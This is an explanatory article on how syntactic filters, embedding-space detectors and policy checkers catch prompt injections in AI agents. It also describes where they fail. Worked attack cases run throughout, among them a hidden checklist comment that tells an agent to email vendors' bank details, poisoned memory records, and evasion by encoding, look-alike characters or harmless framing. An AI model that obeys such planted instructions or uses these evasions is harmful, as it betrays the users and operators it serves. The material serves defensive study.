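# How syntactic filters, embedding detectors and policy checks look for injected instructions in AI agents, and what they miss

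## What is an injected instruction, and where does a detection stack look for it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from someone authorized to give them. The term dates from 2022, when attacks usually targeted chatbots and led to bad answers.

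Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, search or a database. Each tool call is a request to run a named tool with particular arguments, such as the email tool with an address, a subject line and a body. Agents spend much of their time reading material that strangers wrote, and an instruction planted there can lead the agent to make a payment or leak a file. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), said that a successful injection can now set off a chain of real-world actions.

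A common defence is a detection stack, a set of checks around the agent that look for injected instructions or stop the actions they cause. A typical stack has three checks. A syntactic filter checks the form of a text, meaning its phrases, characters, encoding or structure. An embedding-space detector turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. It flags the text if its embedding is far from normal examples or near known attacks. A policy compliance checker tests a proposed action or output against stated rules.

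### One stream of text

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes an agent's operation as a loop. The agent receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and may write out some reasoning. Then it generates a tool call. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the text from which the model generates its next step. The loop then repeats with the longer context.

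A model's context is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are all in the same sequence. Developers put labels between these parts, but the labels are also part of the sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website builds those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks, so the database engine never treats that text as a command.

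A database engine handles commands and data by different routes, so an engineer can enforce the separation. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He writes that a language model has no equivalent separation, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour trusted instructions, mark the untrusted passages or try to detect attacks, but all of these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

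He prefers to compare it to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using those privileges on their behalf. An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and the people who run one have to plan for the attacks that get through.

This argument is about guarantees and doesn't establish how often a given model falls for an injection. That rate can be low for recent models and known attacks. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, ran 43 attacks on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra with no defence around it, and one succeeded. Those attacks were fixed in advance, though, and an attacker who can keep trying is a harder test.

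### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the system's user and types in the instructions, usually to override what the developer wrote. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, without using the system, so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. David C gives the example of a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, directing the model in a recruiter's scoring tool to approve the application. This deceives the recruiter, who is the tool's user.

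OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing and defines it as the work of a third party, neither the user nor the AI. This excludes direct injection, in which the user is the attacker. Researchers mostly use the term for both kinds. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 concern direct injection and 20 concern indirect injection. Indirect injection also scales better for the attacker. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that a single poisoned document in a shared knowledge base affects every user whose question retrieves it.

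Jailbreaking differs from injection, although people often use the words interchangeably. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its maker forbids, typically by wrapping the request in role play, and needs no planted document. The boundary is unclear. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, count attempts to give the model a new persona as direct injection but leave out other jailbreaks. An instruction injected into an agent need not ask for anything a model would refuse on principle. Agents are meant to send emails and pay bills, so training a model to decline dangerous requests does little to stop a harmless-looking payment to the wrong account. The extreme case is the semantically valid attack, an injected instruction that is well formed, plausible in context and within the agent's permissions, but serves the attacker.

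### One document's route through the stack

Shaw describes an attack that passes through every point where a check can be placed. A user asks an agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the company's database. The checklist contains a comment that a human reader does not see. The comment is written as a change of procedure, under which the agent must look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address.

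Nothing is wrong with the user's request, so a check on the user's message passes it. Some stacks check only that message's text. In the chatbot defence that Ahmed and colleagues built, the pattern rules and the learned classifier screen only what the user types. The defence instead marks retrieved documents as having less authority than the operator's instructions.

The agent now proposes its first tool call, to read the file. Before the call runs, the policy compliance checker examines it at what Shaw calls the chokepoint, where software outside the model can veto an action even if an injected instruction has influenced the model. The checker receives the tool's name and arguments, here a file path the user asked for, and allows the call.

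The syntactic filter and the embedding-space detector check the file's text after it comes back and before it joins the context. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark whose defence includes such an early layer, explains that poisoned text can influence the model as soon as the model reads it, so a check on tools comes too late to prevent that. Its filter looks for six families of known patterns, adds up the matches into a score, and allows the text, blocks it or sends it for review.

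The syntactic filter works on the raw characters, so it can find a hidden comment. It has no information about the company, so it cannot establish whether the procedure changed or who wrote the comment. The embedding-space detector represents the same text as numbers, which capture roughly what the text is about but can blur the detail a fraud depends on. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Counts as the Same Task?* that two invoices naming different payees can have embeddings that are close together.

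Suppose both checks pass the file. The model reads the comment and proposes a database query for names and account numbers, which the policy compliance checker then examines. A rule about tools alone would allow the query because the user's task needs the database tool, but a rule about which columns the agent may read would block it. A list of approved addresses would stop the email that follows. In this plain form, the checker receives the full action but none of the text that led to it, so it can't base its decision on where the instruction came from.

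Some injections never reach the chokepoint in a recognisable form. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a hotel listing whose hidden text makes the agent recommend that hotel every time. The agent makes the same searches it would have made anyway, and the harm is in the recommendation. Only a check on the final answer could detect this, and it would need some way of knowing which hotel the agent should have recommended.

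### Counting errors

Two numbers describe how such a stack performs. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags. Both are needed, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also flags every harmless item. Ahmed and colleagues report that their three layers cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% and flagged 4.8% of harmless items.

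A false positive rate of about 5% is a much bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot. In a chatbot it means one annoying refusal in twenty, which may be tolerable, but an agent reads many items in one task, and each can trigger a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags each harmless item with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n items is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5% and ten items, that is 40%. False alarms can also far outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 carries an injection, a detector with a false positive rate of only 1% raises about a hundred false alarms for every real attack it could catch.

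The attack success rate is hard to interpret. An attack succeeds only if the planted text reaches the model, the checks miss it, the model follows it, and the resulting action goes through, so a low rate can come from a failure at any of these points. Shaw audited one benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts never reached the agent, yet each run was still scored as a successful or failed attack. The same benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the arguments. An agent that queried the database for its user could therefore be counted as hijacked. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs, the success rate was 21.7% judging by tool name alone and 1.2% judging by tool and arguments.

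False positives are also easy to mismeasure. Many studies of agents count them as harmless tasks that fail to finish with the defence switched on, but tasks also fail because a file is missing or the model isn't capable enough. The benchmark in Shaw's audit reported a high rate of false rejections for an agent that had no defence and so nothing that could reject a task.

The reported success rate also depends on what is counted. One can report the share of all pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in which the attack succeeds, or count the tasks for which at least one attack succeeds, as Shahriyar and colleagues do. The second method can give a much higher figure from the same runs, and it is closer to the position of an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

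### AgentDojo

Many of the published figures for agent defences come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates a bank account, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office workspace with email, calendar and file storage. Each setting has a list of user tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and a list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent is likely to read, perhaps in the bill.

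Ordinary code then checks the outcome, mostly by comparing the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a second language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases where the agent still completes the user's task, without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases where the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

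Each possible pairing of a task and a goal within a setting is one case. The first version had 629 cases: 40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a method of training models to resist injection, used a later version with 949. All the added cases are in the workspace, whose share rose from 38% to 59%. Averages over all cases are therefore not directly comparable between versions. The difference can be large because some settings are much harder to attack than others. In the 2024 tests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in Slack, while one of the travel goals never succeeded.

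AgentDojo also provided early evidence that detection can make an agent less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues ran a learned detector on every tool result and stopped the agent whenever the detector flagged something. It had so many false positives that the agent became markedly less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later found that adding a detector cut GPT-4o's utility under attack from about 61% to 32%. Part of that loss may come from correct detections, since an agent asked to pay a bill cannot do so if the detector blocks the bill for containing an injection.

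AgentDojo has known faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that some of its injections overwrite information the task depends on, so the agent fails even if it resists the attack. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that at least 5 of the 25 tools that change AgentDojo's simulated world do not behave as advertised. This is a problem because the benchmark scores runs by the state of that world.

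*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most serious criticism of AgentDojo as a test of detectors. Outside material in AgentDojo rarely contains an instruction that the agent should follow, so a detector can score well by treating every instruction as an attack. Li and colleagues built a benchmark in which each task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page. Two widely used detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced the agent's utility on this benchmark to nearly zero.

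Business correspondence often contains instructions from outsiders, and many of them should be followed. For example, an agent that handles a company's bills might read a message saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. The message may be genuine or fraudulent.

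## What does a syntactic filter check, and what does it catch?

A syntactic filter treats an email about a supplier's new bank details as a string of characters and tests it against written rules about form. Most filters follow similar steps. They put the text into a standard form, compare it with a list of phrases, look for hidden or encoded passages, check structure and length, and combine the results into a decision.

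### From raw text to a decision

The first step, normalisation, converts different ways of writing the same words into one form. A Cyrillic "а" looks identical to a Latin "a" but has a different character code, so a program that searches for an English phrase misses a copy containing the Cyrillic letter. Digits standing in for letters cause the same problem, as do encodings such as Base64, which rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

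Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, describe this step for CASCADE, their defence for agents that use a common standard for connecting to tools. CASCADE replaces look-alike characters and undoes seven kinds of encoding. It then runs every rule on four versions of the text: the original, the normalised text, a version with repeated characters collapsed, and one in lower case. Keeping the original is sensible because normalisation can damage harmless text, for example by turning the digits of an order number into letters.

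The phrase rules are usually regular expressions, patterns that each match a family of strings, such as "colour" and "color". CASCADE's rule engine has 93 such patterns in seven categories, including attempts to override instructions, misuse tools and extract data. Swapping other verbs and nouns into known attack phrases produces longer lists. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the web with a list of 3,963 phrases built this way.

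A filter can also look for text that an agent receives but a person doesn't see. GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in a web page's markup, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, also includes some invisible ones. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* covers one range of these, the tag characters, which were originally meant to mark a text's language but could now be used for injection.

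Hidden text is common, and nearly all of it is harmless. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments. After they removed routine markers left by known software, 4.9 million items still had hidden text. Only 2,281 of these addressed an AI agent, and 43 were attacks on someone else's agent.

A filter can delete hidden text without checking whether it is malicious. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers stripped the HTML comments, no model carried out any. But about two thirds of the 2,281 items were notes from projects to their own agents, and deletion would keep those notes from reaching the agents.

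Checks on structure and length also work without a list of attacks. A filter can flag dense punctuation, very long unbroken strings, or strings that look random. One part of CASCADE measures Shannon entropy, which is higher when a string has more distinct characters and they appear with more equal frequency. Passwords and encoded data tend to score higher than ordinary words.

CASCADE's rule engine combines its phrase matches into a risk score out of 100. It ignores weak signals if the text also contains words typical of harmless work, such as "debug" or "explain". The engine flags a text if the score exceeds 50 or a separate set of rules classifies the text as an injection. Depending on the confidence of the match, the chatbot defence by Ahmed and colleagues passes the message on to later checks with a warning, replaces the matching words with a placeholder, or rejects the message.

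### CodeSentinel

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer defence for models that write and review code. These models read a lot of code by strangers, and an attacker can place instructions in parts that have little or no effect on what the program does. CodeSentinel parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and scores four kinds of node: comments, text strings, names, and blocks of code that stand out but are barely connected to the rest of the program. Scoring each node separately keeps the rest of a long file from masking a short instruction.

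The first layer is a syntactic filter. It gives each node n the score

score(n) = max(pattern(n), lexical(n), graph(n))

where each of the three terms lies between 0 and 1.

The pattern score comes from regular expressions. It is high if the node matches a suspicious command or a known way of overriding instructions or changing the model's role.

The lexical score measures odd characters and shapes, such as invisible Unicode, heavy punctuation or a very long unbroken string. It uses ratios of the form (c + ε) / (L + ε), where c is the number of characters of a suspicious kind, L is the node's length and ε is a small constant. Cheng and colleagues include ε to reduce false positives on short names. But adding ε to the top and bottom of a fraction below one raises it, so the formula as printed makes short names look slightly more suspicious.

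The graph score is

graph(n) = salience(n) × (1 − reach(n))

Salience estimates how much the node stands out to a model. Reach estimates how well the node is connected to the running program, by tracing function calls and data flow from the program's starting points. A block with salience 0.9 and reach 0.1 scores 0.81, but the same block with reach 0.9 would score 0.09. The term targets decoys, which are conspicuous pieces of code that distract a model from a security flaw elsewhere.

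The layer flags a node if its score, which is the highest of the three terms, exceeds a threshold. One strong signal is therefore enough, and several weaker ones don't add up. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the layer would flag a node whose terms are 0.8, 0 and 0, but pass a node with 0.6 on all three. Taking the maximum makes a decision easy to explain, since it is always clear which term caused it. But if any one of the three checks scores a harmless node too high, that is enough to cause a false alarm.

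Nodes that the first layer doesn't flag go on to two slower layers, which use a small language model. Layer two looks for fragments to which that model assigns unusually low probability. Layer three replaces a node with something neutral and measures how much the model's predictions change. CodeSentinel then cleans the flagged nodes in the copy of the code that the main model will read.

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel on six published families of attack. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged nodes that were malicious with the share of malicious nodes that a defence flagged. CodeSentinel averaged 0.80, and the best of three rival defences, CodeGarrison, averaged 0.70. CodeGarrison did better only on the decoy attack that the graph score was designed for, by 0.85 to 0.79.

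CodeSentinel also reduced the attack success rate on three commercial models, for example from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Cleaning harmless code lowered the pass rate on one set of programming problems by about 6 percentage points.

These results are for all three layers together, so they can't be credited to the syntactic filter. F1 rose as Cheng and colleagues added layers, and the third layer was the most accurate on its own but also the slowest. Two of the six attack families use natural-looking changes, such as a different variable name, that contain no telltale phrase or odd character.

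### Speed, cost and copied attacks

Syntactic filters are fast. CASCADE's rule engine took a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text on a laptop, while a language model's review on the same machine took about 2.5 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues measured 2.1 milliseconds for pattern matching and 18.4 milliseconds for their learned classifier.

The difference hardly matters for one email, but it does for large collections of text. Khodayari and colleagues considered learned detectors for their search of 1.2 billion web addresses and rejected them as too expensive. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm instead, which looks for all their phrases in a single pass through a text.

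Rules are also easy to audit, because a person can read a rule and see why it matched, but someone still has to check which rules are running. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed CASCADE's decision records, they found that the full system used a different rule module from the engine they had described. The module flagged 53% of harmless texts, compared with 6% for the engine.

Phrase lists work well against attackers who copy each other. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections on the web, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so a modest set of patterns could stop most of these. But they found the injections by searching for known phrases, so their sample leaves out attacks that use other wording. Copies could therefore make up a much smaller share of all attacks.

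### Harmless texts with listed words, harmful texts without them

A syntactic filter checks only a text's form, so it flags harmless texts that contain a listed phrase. About half of the 31,206 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found were not injections. These were typically tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

Nakibly and Babo tried a similar list of 3,721 phrases on a month of GitHub activity. After they excluded text by AI review tools and repository owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false alarms. In 53 of these the phrase was ordinary English, and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. The list did badly partly because many GitHub users write about prompt injection. Phrase lists and learned detectors both need testing on the kind of text they will screen.

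Some of CASCADE's false alarms came from a guard that looks for words such as "password" in outputs, but which the system also ran on the first 100 characters of each input. It rejected 20 of the 21 harmless texts with such a word near the start, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The system's rule module seems to have responded more to format than to content, since it flagged all 747 harmless texts that were wrapped in the format of a tool call, but only 54 of the 774 that were not.

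In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) use a keyword layer to protect an agent's memory, where the agent keeps records of earlier work. The layer rejects records that contain words such as "skip" or "bypass". This rule could easily cause false alarms, for example by rejecting a harmless note that tells the agent to skip duplicate entries. None occurred in their test, in which the full five-layer defence accepted all 326 harmless records. They write that the keyword layer "catches only the naive attacker", but they keep it because it adds almost no overhead.

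Karamchandani and colleagues designed an attack that a syntactic filter misses because the attack contains no listed words and doesn't tell the agent to do anything. It plants false records stating that the agent has already completed a safety check. Against an agent that handles health records, it succeeded in all 50 trials with no defense, and in all 50 with a filter based on known jailbreak terms. The filter also made no difference for a question-answering agent or a shopping agent, where the attack succeeded about half the time.

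The remaining failures of the chatbot defence are similar. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, 32 attacks got through all three layers. Twelve used new phrasing that neither the pattern rules nor the classifier detected. Another eight were mild suggestions in retrieved documents, which the defence scans with a shorter phrase list. The list didn't match them because they contained no explicit command to override anything.

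A short list of patterns can keep false alarms very low, but it will miss most attacks. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested a five-pattern filter on legal contracts, which are full of legitimate instructions. It flagged 0.29% of 683 commercial contracts and none of 510 public ones, but caught only 22% of the instructions the researchers planted for an AI reviewer. Even so, none of the eleven learned detectors in the study beat it on both measures.

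Broader rules catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. CASCADE's rule engine caught 61% of attacks, while the module that flagged 53% of harmless texts caught 84% of attacks. Both detection rates were measured on the texts used to develop the system, so performance on new texts may be worse.

Better phrase lists would not help with the supplier's email, because a genuine notice and a fraudulent one can be identical except for the account number, and nothing about the number's form is suspicious. A policy compliance checker would instead compare the number with an approved list.

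### Strict format checks

A filter can also specify what it allows and reject everything else. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a strict version called a byte-level gate. The gate accepts only a small set of characters, such as unaccented letters and digits, and rejects malformed requests without interpreting them.

Each request must also arrive in a signed envelope. The sending program encodes the user's text and adds a time limit and a single-use number. It then computes an authentication code, a short string that depends on the contents and on a secret key. The server recomputes the code and rejects the request if the codes don't match. The time limit and the number prevent an attacker from resending an old request.

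A valid envelope shows that a program with the key sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't show who wrote the text inside or what instructions the text contains. If an email program with the key forwarded a fraudulent invoice, the envelope would still be valid.

Schwarz expects the gate to stop attacks that use look-alike characters, but the design limits characters only in the envelope. The text inside can use all of Unicode so that people can write in any language. Encoding turns a Cyrillic letter into permitted characters just as it does a Latin one, so the gate would let it through. A filter would still have to normalise the text after decoding it.

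Countermind is a proposed design, and Schwarz says that its planned tests "have not yet been conducted". The attack success rates in the paper's tables, under 1% for direct injection and 10% for indirect injection, are the results he expects.

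## How does an embedding-space detector decide that a text is suspicious?

An embedding-space detector compares the supplier's email with other texts mainly by subject rather than exact wording, so it can catch a reworded attack that a phrase list would miss.

### From a text to a list of numbers

A separate, usually small language model called an encoder produces the embedding. It splits the text into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each token, taking the surrounding words into account. As Ayub and Majumdar explain in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024), the word "apple" gets different numbers depending on whether the text is about the fruit or the company. Many encoders then average these lists to get one list for the whole text. An encoder's embeddings are all the same length, whether the text is a one-line message or a full page. The three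 encoders that Ayub and Majumdar used produce 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers.

The individual numbers mean little by themselves. What matters is where a text's embedding lies relative to others.

Detectors usually measure closeness by treating each embedding as a vector, an arrow from the origin, and looking at the angle between two arrows. The cosine distance between vectors u and v is one minus the cosine of that angle θ:

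d(u, v) = 1 − cos θ = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. If every vector has length 1, the cosine is u · v.

### Distance from normal texts

One kind of detector, the anomaly detector, needs only examples of normal text. In its simplest form, it averages their embeddings to find a centre and flags any text whose embedding is too far from that centre.

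This invented example uses two numbers per embedding instead of hundreds. The normal centre is (1, 0), and the detector flags any text whose embedding is at a cosine distance above 0.3 from it. All the vectors have length 1, so the distance is one minus the embedding's first number.

| Text | Embedding | Distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt override of the agent's instructions | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72 | Flag (correct) |
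| Attacker's plausible business request | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | Pass (missed attack) |
| Genuine but unusual message | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | Flag (false alarm) |

Raising the threshold to 0.5 would remove the false alarm and still catch the override. But no threshold can catch the plausible request without also flagging the genuine message, because the request is closer to the centre than the genuine message is.

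*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate anomaly detector, fitted to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It uses three encoders, compares each new text with its nearest neighbours among the safe prompts, and scores how unusual the resulting pattern is. Comparing neighbours makes sense because real embeddings don't gather at a central point. When the researchers plotted 10,000 safe texts, most lay in a hollow shell around the average.

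With its threshold set to catch 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best rival. However, the safe texts were instructions written for chatbots and the harmful ones were tweets, so the detector may partly be separating instructions from tweets rather than safe text from harmful text.

The main attraction of an anomaly detector is that it works without a catalogue of attacks, but it can only catch attacks that look unusual. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts "must deviate from natural language patterns" to work. This is reasonable for many jailbreaks, which have to get around a model's training. It is much less convincing for an agent that pays bills, because an attacker can ask it to pay a bill in ordinary language.

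### Similarity to known attacks

A detector can also compare new text with known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the operator stores embeddings of known attacks in a database and flags any text whose similarity to one of them exceeds a threshold. The operator can add newly discovered attacks without retraining the detector. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) describes a version that first reduces a request to its essence, so that the surrounding text has less influence on the comparison. If any stored attack is similar enough, this version retrieves up to five of the closest. Otherwise it passes the request to a separate classification step.

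This works like a phrase list that can also match paraphrases, and it still depends on what is in the list. Suppose the database in the example contains only the blunt override. The override's cosine similarity is 0.54 to the attacker's plausible request and 0.94 to the genuine but unusual message. A threshold of 0.8 would flag the genuine message and let the attack through.

### A classifier trained on both

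A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of harmless and malicious texts. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, separates the two groups with a straight line, or a flat boundary in more than two dimensions. In the example, no straight line separates the normal centre and the genuine message from the two attacks. A more flexible classifier could separate the four points, but it would need training examples that resemble the plausible request.

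Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room for a boundary, but it is still not obvious that one exists. Ayub and Majumdar gathered 467,057 prompts, 24% of them malicious, and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. They saw no clear separation between malicious and benign prompts. This is weak evidence against a boundary, because one of their methods for reducing the embeddings to two dimensions kept only about a quarter of the original variation.

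The classifiers that Ayub and Majumdar trained give a better indication. They measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. With the best of the three encoders, logistic regression reached 0.637, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.764. So the embeddings contained some information about which prompts were malicious, but logistic regression, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, extracted little of it.

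### Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection

*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares each text with a clean version of itself instead of a general idea of normal. Drift is the cosine distance between the two embeddings. This approach is appealing because an unusual but genuine message should be very close to its own clean version, so it should no longer cause a false alarm.

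Sekar and colleagues took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a collection of emails from a public contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to sort the emails into five categories, such as jailbreaks and attempts to override the task, and to rewrite each email without the attack. This produced about 86,000 pairs, each with an attack and its clean version. They added about as many pairs in which both texts were clean.

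They tested a version of Sentence-BERT, a dedicated embedding model, and encoders taken from three language models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. For each encoder, they fitted two bell curves to the drift scores, one for clean pairs and one for attacks, and looked for a threshold near the point where the curves cross, aiming to flag no more than 3% of clean pairs.

On 51,603 test pairs, accuracy was between 95.3% and 95.6% for the three language models and 90.8% for Sentence-BERT. The false positive rate ranged from 1.7% to 5.5%, and the Llama 3 encoder exceeded the 3% target. The detection rates are less certain because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. One lists an overall detection rate of 81.8% for Sentence-BERT, which can't be right if its rate is at least 86.2% in every category of attack, as the other table shows.

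The threshold rule aims to flag about half of all pairs. Half of the test pairs were attacks, so the rule had a good estimate of the attack rate built in. An ordinary inbox contains very few attacks, so an operator would have to set the threshold some other way.

The larger problem is that the method needs a clean counterpart for each email. The experiment supplied one, but a deployed system receives only the email and has no record of what it would have contained without the attack. The system could ask a language model to rewrite every incoming message, as Sekar and colleagues did to build their data. That would add a slow step to a method whose main advantage is speed, and it would expose the rewriting model to the injection. If the rewriting were reliable, the system could also give the agent the rewritten text and would have less need for a detector. Comparing the email with a typical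 one would avoid the rewriting, but the method would then be an ordinary anomaly detector and would again raise false alarms on unusual messages.

The rewriting doesn't look reliable either. Sekar and colleagues print one sample pair for each category, and four of the five "clean" versions still ask for an email to be sent to the attacker's address. GPT-3.5 removed fake system markers, claims of authority and scrambled text but kept the request. Five samples are too few to show how common this is in the whole dataset. Where it happens, the drift score measures how the attack is presented rather than what it requests, and training teaches the encoder to treat a politely worded version of the same request as clean.

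"Zero-shot" normally means that a method works without training examples of the task. Sekar and colleagues, however, trained each encoder further (fine-tuned it) on labelled pairs of both kinds, using about a tenth of their training data, or roughly 12,000 pairs. They say the design is "zero-shot after the fine tuning of the encoder", but most supervised detectors also need no further examples after training. The test emails came from the same contest as the training emails, so the results don't establish how well the method would work on other kinds of attack.

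### Reflex-Guard

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built the chatbot defence) is a more conventional detector. It decodes any Base64 in a prompt and converts the prompt into 384 numbers with a small encoder. A classifier then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. By default, Reflex-Guard blocks prompts that score 0.25 or more.

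One study trained seven classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from one source and 13,000 harmless ones from another. The test set had 2,568 harmful prompts from three new sources and 2,000 harmless prompts from the same source as the harmless training prompts. The best classifier caught 95.9% of the harmful prompts, and 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. It therefore raised about 120 false alarms, or 6% of the harmless prompts. The encoder and classifier together took about 45 milliseconds per prompt, much longer than pattern matching takes but far less than a review by a large language model.

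Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.984 on Reflex-Guard's data, compared with 0.637 in Ayub and Majumdar's study. Better encoders may explain some of the gap, but the choice of data probably matters more. Nearly all of Ayub and Majumdar's prompts, both harmless and malicious, came from a single collection. Reflex-Guard's harmless prompts all came from one collection and its harmful prompts came from others, so a classifier could do well partly by learning how the collections differ.

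Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues then tried three families of jailbreak that differ in how they hide a harmful request:

- Some attacks add a string of noise to the request. Reflex-Guard caught all 60, with an average score of 0.79.
- Others encode the request in Base64. It caught all 100, with an average score of 0.63. Without the decoding step it caught only 7%, which is a good argument for running a syntactic filter's normalisation before computing any embedding.
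- A third family, DrAttack, places the request inside a harmless-looking structure, such as a research or teaching scenario. Reflex-Guard caught none of the 60, and the average score was 0.05.

Their explanation is that benign framing weakens the harmful signal and moves the embedding towards the region between the harmful and harmless clusters. One plausible reason is that Reflex-Guard's encoder averages over all the tokens in a prompt, so a request contributes less to the embedding when more harmless text surrounds it.

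They recommend a threshold of 0.03 for such attacks and report that it catches all 60 with no false alarms. But they also put most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. They say that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027, yet the default threshold of 0.25 produced about 120 false alarms, which would require harmless prompts to score far higher. The failure at the default threshold is clear enough, but the 0.03 threshold needs another test.

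Reflex-Guard screens prompts that a user types, and Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues did not test it on indirect injection. Dilution could well be worse there, because an attacker can bury one sentence in a long, otherwise legitimate document. A detector can score the document in pieces so that the injected sentence makes up more of the text being scored, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

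### Perplexity

Some detectors measure how unusual a text is without computing an embedding. They use perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict from the ones before it. For a text x of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where P is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. CodeSentinel's second layer relies on the same idea when it looks for improbable fragments of code.

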